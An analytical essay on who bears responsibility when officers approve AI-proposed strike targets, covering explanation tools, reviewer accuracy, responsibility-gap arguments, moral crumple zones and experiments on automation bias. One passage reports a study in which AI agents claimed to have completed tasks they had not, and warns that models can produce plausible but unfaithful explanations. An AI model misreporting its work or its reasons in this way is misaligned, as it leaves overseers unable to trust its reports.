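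Babushkina argues that you have a duty to ask whether a program's output is a good reason to believe that an animal is a dog. If it isn't, you don't have enough information to decide, and you should look for other confirmation or accept that you are taking a moral risk.

She also distinguishes being ready to take the blame for a harm from trying to prevent it. An officer might sincerely announce at the start of her shift that she takes full responsibility for everything she approves, but this doesn't make anyone in the building safer, and she still has to look at the file.

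Babushkina also says that a correct belief based on this kind of output is largely a matter of luck, and that nobody should use AI in decisions without another way to check the truth. That seems too strong. When a well-tested system is right about familiar cases, it isn't just luck, and a blood test doesn't guarantee the truth either. But her example shows how a good record can mislead. Someone who looked only at the success rate would never learn that the program was picking out the snow.

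### Whether to believe the explanation

Some tools can reveal that sort of mistake. Baum, Mantel and colleagues discuss one called LIME, which builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for inputs similar to the one in question, then highlights the features that mattered most. If LIME highlights the snow, the user knows something is wrong.

However, the user then sees an explanation of the simpler model. Durán and Jongsma object that such a tool is itself opaque. It may produce an attractive heat map, but the user has no independent reason to believe that the map represents what happened inside the original system. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that explanations will be approximate, and note that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify something far more complex. This is a fair answer to the complaint that an explanation leaves things out, but it doesn't help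 if the explanation is wrong.

Language models make this problem worse because they can write a fluent explanation of almost anything. An officer who asks one why it proposed a building as a target might receive a clear paragraph about night deliveries. She needs to know whether the deliveries influenced the proposal or whether the model came up with a plausible explanation afterwards.

Some recent, indirect evidence suggests that she should be cautious. Baum and colleagues' 2026 paper on AI agents cites a study in which researchers probed working agents for failures and found that some reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. A model's account of its own reasons is harder to check than whether it completed a task. The paper also cites evidence that language models handle neatly packaged moral cases well but struggle to pick out what matters morally in a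 noisy context. An explanation could therefore be accurate about the deliveries and still leave out the children. Lange adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can alert people to a human expert's mistakes.

One way to test an explanation is to remove the data it cites and run the model again. If the explanation cites the deliveries, and the model proposes the same building with the same score without them, the deliveries probably had little effect on the proposal. A duty officer can't run such tests in the middle of a shift, but a testing team could run them on several hundred proposals and tell her how often the explanations held up. She would then still be relying on a track record, in this case that of the explanations.

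Even an accurate explanation of a system's output doesn't show that the system is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which defends the reliability view, considers an algorithm that classifies people as criminals or non-criminals. It argues that someone who relies on the algorithm's inner workings may feel justified in believing the verdict, whereas someone who looks for outside evidence of reliability will find that the algorithm is unreliable. An approver therefore needs to know both how well the software performs in general and why it proposed this target.

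### What reviewing a thousand targets achieves

An invented example shows how much depends on whether a reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones. A system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer approves 98 per cent of the right ones, or 882. The result then depends on how many of the 100 wrong ones she also approves.

| Wrong targets she stops | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
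|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 98 | 980 | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 932 | 5.4% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 892 | 1.1% |

In the first row, she approves 98 per cent of targets whether they are right or wrong, so one approved target in ten is wrong, the same share as before her review. She stops two wrong strikes, but rejecting one proposal in fifty at random would stop as many on average.

This reviewer's judgment doesn't improve on the system's, so the argument for complete deference is correct about her. If a wrong strike were no worse than a missed target, her superiors would do slightly better by approving the whole list. But they could instead conclude that a system that is wrong one time in ten isn't fit to choose what to bomb until somebody can reliably tell which of its proposals are wrong.

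Even the best reviewer in the three rows approves 89 per cent of proposals, and the other two approve 98 and 93 per cent. A force could find out which row its reviewers match by slipping in proposals it knows are wrong, set up so that approval would not trigger a strike, and counting how many they approve.

Journalists have reported reviews of about 20 seconds in Gaza. At that rate, the 1,000 reviews take 5.6 hours, which fits into one shift. At 10 minutes each, they take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Longer reviews don't guarantee the bottom row, because a reviewer who can see only a map and a score will learn little more in 10 minutes than in 20 seconds. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes, even when they have time to question it. But no one can open a file, compare the photographs and call an analyst in 20 seconds, so a force that allows no more time than that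 rules out such checks.

### When not knowing is an excuse

As with John and the treadmill, ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. Lang and colleagues explain that the philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for culpably putting oneself in a worse position to know. The blame for a later mistake then traces back to that act.

The unhurried officer is culpable for her ignorance because she chose not to open the images. The unlucky officer's ignorance excuses her because there was nothing to find. Somebody else committed the benighting act in the rushed officer's case, by allowing only eight seconds for each proposal and denying access to the file.

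Babushkina says that an AI system is not like a gun to the head, because its users remain free and can get the information they need. They may therefore be to blame for letting their knowledge decline, unless someone deceived or forced them. This fits the unhurried officer well, but the rushed officer couldn't get the information, even though nobody forced her.

Her ignorance can therefore excuse her for failing to spot the children, but not for approving strikes blind, because she wasn't ignorant of that.

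How much blame she deserves depends on facts the case leaves open. She may or may not have had someone to complain to. Rejecting every proposal might have done little harm, or it might have left rockets in place that killed people the next morning. If her superiors had assured her that analysts had already verified every building, and she had no reason to doubt it, she could reasonably have thought her glance was a formality. If the assurance was false, most of the fault would lie with whoever gave it. *Don't blame me* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly what they are responsible for, partly so that they don't end up as scapegoats.

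Choosing to use an opaque system can itself be a benighting act. Lang and colleagues say that clinicians and hospitals aren't responsible for such a system's outputs, but are responsible for "voluntary epistemic blindness" when they choose to rely on it. They add that refusing a more accurate system leaves patients exposed to human error, so people will be culpably ignorant of something whichever they choose. But if they chose the better of two imperfect options, it is hard to see why that ignorance would be culpable. Commanders, however, can usually use the software and also give reviewers the time and files to check it. Writing about AI agents, Baum and colleagues argue that if proper oversight is impossible, the duty is to postpone using the system.

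A commander who gives one reviewer an eight-hour shift to check 1,000 buildings proposed as targets can work out beforehand that she will have about 29 seconds for each. He doesn't know which buildings are listed wrongly, and he can truthfully say so afterwards about any one of them. But if he knows that the system is wrong one time in ten, he also knows that about 100 of the 1,000 shouldn't be on the list and that she will have little chance of finding them. If he doesn't know the error rate because he never asked anyone to measure it, he is at fault for not knowing.

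## The responsibility gap and whether human approval closes it

A commander who schedules 1,000 reviews in one shift is at fault, so he can be blamed when his reviewer approves a mistaken target. Some philosophers think that machines can also kill people without anyone being at fault. If they are right, it matters whether adding a human approver would make someone responsible.

### The argument from unpredictable machines

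People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for the harm it does. If a crane drops its load because the driver ignored the manual, the driver is at fault. If the cause was a bad weld, the manufacturer is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn upset this arrangement. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about war. Together, their arguments run as follows:

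1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict everything it will do.
3. So neither are responsible for what it does unpredictably.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
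6. So it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Steps 1 to 3 come from Matthias, who thought that society must either stop using learning machines, which he called unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. Sparrow considered the weapon's designers, the commander who ordered its use and the weapon itself, and found that none of them could satisfactorily be held responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) summarises the usual reasons: it seems unfair to blame people for what they no longer control, and a machine has no consciousness and can't be punished.

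The argument applies only to wrongful killings by a machine in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Oimann separates these hard cases, which could leave a responsibility gap, from easy ones, such as when an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians.

In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. This also differs from cases where several people are responsible and the difficulty is working out how much each contributed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship had design faults.

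### When a person approves each act

Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act alone, and requiring human approval seems an obvious way to close the responsibility gap. The duty officer can predict what the aircraft will do if she approves a strike, and she can prevent the strike by rejecting the proposal.

But the rushed officer can't tell whether the software is right about the building. She knows that its proposals are sometimes wrong but not which ones, just as a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that it sometimes attacks the wrong target but not when. So the argument applies to the officer almost as well as to the commander.

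Her case doesn't yet leave a gap, because someone chose to give her eight seconds. But suppose that choice was reasonable. Rockets from hidden stores are hitting a town every few minutes. Engineers have tested the software thoroughly and found that it is wrong about one proposal in 10,000. The commander concludes, on good evidence, that longer reviews would cost more lives than they saved. The officer then approves the one bad proposal, and nine civilians die. She couldn't have known it was bad, the commander's decision was justified, and the engineers were careful. It is hard to name anyone who deserves blame, and her approval doesn't change that.

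An approver who can judge the recommendation narrows the responsibility gap, because she is to blame if she carelessly misses a mistake. But her approval doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame for every wrongful death. The unlucky officer judged well, and nine people still died. This has little to do with software, since a human analyst who had watched the building until dusk would have made the same mistake.

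### Tracing blame back to earlier decisions

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that learning machines create no new gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, not the child, even though the officer had no control over where the child pointed the gun. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows what kinds of mistake to expect, though not which ones it will make. The chapter argues that he is responsible for the result, like a driver who risks a seizure at the wheel. It concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

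This is a rather low standard for responsibility. A nurse who vaccinates thousands of people knows that one of them may have a severe reaction. If one does, she doesn't deserve blame, even though she knowingly took the risk, because the risk was worth taking. Anyone who approves air strikes also knows that some of them will kill civilians. If knowing this were enough for blame, the unlucky officer would be as blameworthy as the unhurried one. The officer who armed the child is to blame because he should not have armed a child, and his knowledge of the danger makes it worse. To trace blame back to a commander, one has to show that the risk he took was unjustified.

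Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. They conclude that wherever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

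Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people believe in responsibility gaps because they make one of two mistakes. Some see a terrible accident and assume that it must be somebody's fault. Others look only at the people closest to the harm and overlook those who set things up. In their example, a factory machine fails and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because installing the missing safety measures was never their job. The safety officers and facility managers, whose job it was, are indirectly to blame.

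Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap if it can cause things to happen but can't respond to moral reasons as well as it should. Their human example is a drunk driver, who can still steer but is less able to notice reasons to brake and act on them in time. He exposes other people to an unacceptable risk even when he gets home safely. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that there is a duty to close control gaps, and that for artificial agents this duty falls at least partly on those who design, make and regulate them.

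The rushed officer seems to have a control gap too, since she couldn't respond to the children in the yard. Unlike the drunk driver, she didn't impair herself, so the duty to close the gap falls mainly on whoever designed her job. That duty exists before anyone dies, which is an advantage of thinking about control rather than blame.

The incoherence argument is less convincing as an answer to Sparrow. His premise is that nobody should wage war in a way that leaves no one who could justly bear responsibility, and this doesn't require blame to be fitting after an autonomous weapon kills someone. Similarly, it is wrong for a firm to burn its accounts, even though nobody can have a reason to audit them afterwards, since auditing them is then impossible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also define the gap only in terms of blame, but the relatives of the dead may want an explanation or an apology from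 someone who isn't at fault.

### Several people responsible at once

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats responsibility as shared by the group. In his example, a soldier reports that a man is digging, apparently to plant a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts correctly judge that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action because each person does their part believing that together they will achieve a goal they share. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

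Miller adds that institutions can close gaps by redesigning a role so that its holder has a duty nobody had before, and by disciplining her if she neglects it. He suggests that when many people contribute to a very bad outcome, the law might also hold the military unit criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders than for their subordinates.

Suppose software replaces the analysts. Miller argues that machines can't take part in a joint action, because they don't share a goal with anyone. The team has therefore lost the people who would have answered for the judgment that the man was planting a bomb. Miller proposes keeping a human analyst, who would check the software's selection against further close-up images and resist the temptation to rely too much on the software.

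The weakness of this approach is that an institution can easily write a duty into a job description without making it possible to fulfill. An army could declare the rushed officer "responsible for verifying every target" without giving her any means of verifying one. It would then have someone to discipline but no better check on the software, so the new duty would close the gap only formally. Miller himself says that those who design these roles and the equipment must enable people to exercise moral judgment responsibly.

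Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is too much responsibility rather than too little. In *AI and Responsibility*, he defends what he calls strict answerability, which holds that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. His model is Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents may ask the driver to account for what happened, and that the driver owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

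Kiener builds his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that reasons persist when people fail to act on them. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and you don't go, you have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution he should have but still failed to avoid hitting a child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. If he told them that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would wrong them further.

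With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when the fog seems to clear. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes.

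He does exclude people who merely stood ready to cause the harm. If Carol's faulty backup system would have crashed the car but never activated, she isn't answerable for the crash. Likewise, the commander who secretly watched the unhurried officer's screen, ready to make her approve, isn't answerable for the strike because he didn't cause it, though he has a good deal to explain about his own conduct.

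According to Kiener, this abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma because it is impractical to demand answers from everyone, and arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. His account suggests a partial way out. He allows that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. Investigators who started with the person who set the threshold for proposals would therefore not be choosing arbitrarily.

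Critics may object that answering isn't a form of responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for instance, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which the lorry driver's accident doesn't. Others may accept strict answerability but say blame is still missing. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. That seems right about accidents, but it is less comforting if forty people each truthfully explain that they did their best and none of them can say why the software chose that building.

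### Whether a gap could be a good thing

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) question the assumption that responsibility gaps are always bad. They imagine a government choosing whether to have human officials decide applications for financial aid or use an AI system that makes equally many mistakes of the same kinds. On the usual view, the officials are the better choice because someone will then be responsible when an applicant wrongly gets nothing. Mainz and colleagues think this is also a reason against using officials, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. They assume for the sake of argument that gaps exist, and they accept that other considerations may outweigh this one.

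Wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer partly through its consequences, such as guilt, blame or losing a job. Mainz and colleagues think that being responsible for wrongdoing is also bad for them in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who fought back in self-defence, and nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. You would still hope it wasn't Anna. John Danaher has argued along related lines that machines could relieve people of the burden of tragic choices, but Mainz and colleagues' argument applies even when the right choice is obvious.

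One objection is that automation would also deprive officials of the chance to do good. Mainz and colleagues reply by comparing two scenarios. In the first, you assess two job applications and get both right. In the second, you assess four, get three right and reject the fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. If a right decision were worth plus 10 and a wrong one minus 10, both scenarios would score 20, yet the first seems clearly better. The example shows that some wrongs outweigh a right decision, though an honest clerical error might count for less than prejudice.

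A larger problem is that the decision-maker benefits while the people harmed lose someone who could answer to them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* plays down this loss, arguing that engineers can prevent a repeat by repairing the software and that a funeral can honour a dead soldier's dignity without anyone being punished. But somebody has to be responsible for making the repair, and a family may not accept a funeral in place of an acknowledgement from those who killed their relative.

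The argument is much weaker for the unhurried duty officer than for the rushed one. Removing the unhurried officer would spare her some guilt, but it would also remove the only person who could have opened the photograph. The rushed officer's approval burdens her without protecting anyone, so there is a real case against asking her for it. Even so, it would be better to give her the time and the file than to let the software strike alone.

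### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility for cases where nobody would otherwise be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A person of sufficiently high standing voluntarily accepts responsibility for the weapon's actions beforehand.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a similar idea in 2022, which they call the moral gambit. A person who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something nobody predicted, but accepts responsibility for whatever it does, hoping that nothing will go wrong. The person must accept this responsibility willingly and with a good understanding of the system, so nobody can order them to accept it. Taddeo and Blanchard also want the armed forces to buy systems whose workings people can interpret,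 to audit their use and to set up ways of putting mistakes right. They restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the person would be gambling with other people's lives.

The duty officer's software proposes strikes that kill people, so if its mistakes are similarly unpredictable, Taddeo and Blanchard's restriction would bar her and her commander from making the gambit. The gambit also could not make a blameless person guilty, because what happens after a commander signs a form does not make him careless for having signed it. His signature can, however, settle who will answer for the outcome. Kiener argues more generally that if one of the many answerable people steps forward, others can hold that person responsible without choosing a target arbitrarily.

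*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) doubts that armed forces would keep such a promise. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which described a military justice system that relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether cases went to trial. Commanders had little reason to pursue a case that might call their own conduct into question.

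Chomanski then supposes that the armed forces did enforce responsibility strictly, and foresees the opposite problem. Officers would learn that they will be blamed for a strike that goes wrong but rarely for one they refused to make. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

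Chomanski admits that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators, and excessive caution seems less clearly a fault when the alternative is bombing a building. But refusing a strike can also cost lives, as it would in the town under rocket fire. His worry about excessive caution applies mainly to a system that punishes bad outcomes. If a force disciplined people for failing to check and protected those who had checked properly, a careful officer would have less to fear from approving a justified strike. An officer who had time to check but didn't would risk discipline even if the building turned out to be a weapons store.

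### The moral crumple zone

Institutions may also hold the wrong person responsible, a danger the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish thought this could happen by accident or by design.

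One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. It was easy to blame them because they were at the controls, and harder to see the contribution of the people who had designed the panel and the training.

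Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious errors, but the automation had given them few chances to keep up the skills they needed when it stopped working. An approver who sees hundreds of sound proposals before a bad one could similarly be out of practice at spotting errors.

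Both cases show that a person can be both at fault and in a crumple zone. An approver's mistake therefore doesn't settle whether blaming her is fair. Blame is fair to the extent that she had the means to catch the error and neglected to use them. It becomes unfair when her superiors blame her for what she had no means of catching, or use her real mistake to avoid questions about their own.

It is harder to tell whether an institution put her there to absorb blame, since few would say so. If the aircraft would strike the same buildings without her and only the name in the incident report would change, her approval isn't working as a check. That could be an oversight, but it begins to look deliberate if her superiors know that reviewers catch almost nothing, keep the time limit as it is and tell the public that a human approves every strike. Sending a rejected proposal to somebody else without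 investigating why the officer rejected it also suggests that they want a signature rather than a check.

### Which replies hold for each officer

There is no responsibility gap in the unhurried officer's case, because she is herself to blame. Her superiors share the blame if they knew that reviewers seldom opened the files but did nothing about it. She would be in a crumple zone only if the inquiry stopped with her.

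For the rushed officer, the reply about control gaps is the most useful, because it identifies what was wrong before the strike and who should have fixed it. Most of the blame belongs to those people, unless they had a justification, such as the rockets landing on the town. Miller's reply works for the officer's superiors, who designed her role, but it can't make her responsible for a check she couldn't perform. She is still answerable on Kiener's account, because she contributed to the deaths and had a duty to guard against them. Her honest answer would be that she had eight seconds and couldn't see the file. That would tell the relatives little about why the building was on the list, but they would know whom to ask next.

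The officer with the six countdowns fits Kiener's condition less neatly, because she let a strike happen rather than causing it in the ordinary way, and he sets aside the difficulties with omissions. Miller is more helpful. He accepts some weapons with a human on the loop, but normally requires their supervisors to have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgment about each target. If her six countdowns started together, she had an average of ten seconds for each. Miller allows exceptions, for example when a huge number of attackers arrive at once or a single attacker would otherwise kill civilians on a massive scale. In such cases, he holds the commanders who chose to use the weapon responsible for the outcome. Nothing in the duty officer's story suggests such an emergency, so her commander has to justify switching modes at all. The officer deserves blame only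 if she ignored a warning in plain view.

Nobody is to blame in the unlucky officer's case, unless someone should have kept watch on the building overnight. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the deaths an accident and say that no blame is missing. That answers the question of blame well, but it leaves the relatives with nobody to speak to. Strict answerability gives them someone. Kiener argues that even a family who already know that the lorry driver took care are entitled to hear it from him. The officer can likewise tell the relatives what was in the file, what she asked the analyst and why she approved the strike. A statement from the army's press office would be a poor replacement.

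## Experiments on people who decide with an AI adviser

On Kiener's account, the unlucky officer owes the relatives an answer even though she did nothing wrong. She is more likely to give one willingly if she feels responsible for the strike. An approver who thinks the software made the decision has less reason to explain herself to anyone afterwards, and perhaps less reason to check the next proposal. Researchers have tested how people, mostly students, cadets and online volunteers, behave and feel in roughly the officer's position.

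### One option or six

*Don't blame me* describes an experiment in which 274 online volunteers oversaw a delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos of its flights. In each video, an alarm signalled an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The volunteer had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one.

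Afterwards, the volunteers rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with one option agreed less than those in any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six options, so having fewer options apparently made people feel less responsible only when they had just one.

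The group with one option also made the best decisions, which is unsurprising, since the AI had already found the right answer for them. The group with two options did not do significantly better than the group with six. The AI's restrictions therefore improved decisions only in the group whose sense of responsibility fell. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't rise to make up the difference.

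Like the volunteers who had one option, the duty officer sees a single proposal, which she can reject. But she might feel more like the volunteers who had two options, because rejecting a strike leaves the building standing. In the experiment, rejecting was hardly a real alternative, since a drone in trouble needed some action, and the volunteers rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. An experiment in which rejecting the proposal prevented the harm would better test her case, and that of a doctor when software recommends ending life support.

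The tenth emergency makes the result harder to interpret. Nobody could have saved the drone, however many options they had, yet people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. *Don't blame me* concludes that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but in that emergency the appearance of a choice was enough. The paper warns that designers might be tempted to supply "pseudo-choices". For example, a commander who wanted his officers to feel responsible could add a second button that had no effect on the outcome.

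Earlier mistakes may also explain part of the result. The volunteers with several options had made more mistakes in the first nine emergencies, and some of them may have felt responsible for the last crash because they had already caused others.

### Measuring the sense of agency

A rating on a scale depends on what people are willing to report. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* defines the sense of agency as the experience of initiating one's actions and controlling their outcomes. It warns that direct questions about it may be open to "demand characteristics", cues that lead participants to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just crashed a drone may also want to look conscientious or avoid blame.

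Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge this delay as shorter than the delay between two tones they did nothing to produce. The key press seems to happen slightly later than it did, and the tone slightly earlier. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and many treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Suppose the real delay is always 500 milliseconds, and a participant estimates 350 when she chose the action and 450 when somebody ordered it. A researcher would infer that the ordered action felt less like her own.

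*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) applied this method to people who could give a "victim" electric shocks, sometimes by free choice and sometimes under orders. Participants estimated delays on a scale from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. Because people use such scales differently, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their estimates and divided the results by that person's standard deviation. For someone who averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100, an estimate of 300 would score minus 1. The scores differed significantly between chosen and ordered shocks, and the size of this difference varied between junior cadets and civilian students.

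The same method could compare targets that an officer identified herself with targets that software proposed, and might show that approved outcomes feel more remote on average. But psychologists disagree about what temporal binding measures. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* notes that it also occurs when people only watch someone else act. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found a similar effect without any intended action, and adds that intention had a rather small influence where it did matter. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024), a growing body of research suggests that the effect depends on seeing one event as the cause of another.

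If that is right, a short estimate may indicate only that the participant thought the key press caused the tone. The duty officer knows that her approval led to the strike, but she may doubt whether the decision was hers. An estimate in milliseconds doesn't separate believing that one caused an outcome from believing that one decided on it. The delays also differ, since the tone follows the key press almost at once, while an aircraft may take many minutes to reach the building.

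### Simulated decisions to kill

Felt responsibility matters less if people accept whatever the machine proposes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people abandon their own judgment about a strike. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

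In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people's initial answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 online participants, they reversed in 67 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. They were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so they didn't follow the robot indiscriminately.

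The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their decisions in 68 per cent of cases when a humanlike robot with facial expressions disagreed, and in 65 per cent when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box, which is much more like a duty officer's screen.

Participants would have found it hard to notice that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have. Suppose a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and a good robot 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 63 per cent of rounds and both wrong in 3 per cent, so they will agree in 66 per cent, or about eight rounds in twelve. The random robot agreed in about six. Nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right, so they had to judge the robot on that small difference. On average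 they rated it as better at the task than themselves. This belief was false, but they had little chance of finding that out, and given the belief it made sense to follow the robot.

In both experiments, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident (about 66 per cent) than those who changed it to match the robot's (about 50 per cent). This fits with a series of experiments at the University of New South Wales in Canberra in 2024, which the Australian Army Research Centre describes. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without AI that helped to interpret what they saw. In simple situations, where people trusted what they saw, the AI had no significant influence on their choices.

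Holbrook and colleagues propose, as one remedy, making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. But their participants had already given an answer when the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Forming a view first may protect people only if they can go back to the evidence, and these participants could no longer see the images.

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. The experiments also predate current AI models. A better model would not have changed the robot's advice, which was random, but people's knowledge of AI and their trust in it may have changed since then.

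### Identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

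People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when an AI advised them. The chance was 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much, as in automation bias.

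In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To find cases of automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking carefully.

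The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, but those figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

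Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Still, the result counts against the idea that soldiers will inevitably defer to machines.

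The study also classes about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups as "algorithm aversion", meaning that someone rejected correct advice. That would be serious, because rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

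But the 45 per cent is probably too high. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that all of them were included. If so, someone who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

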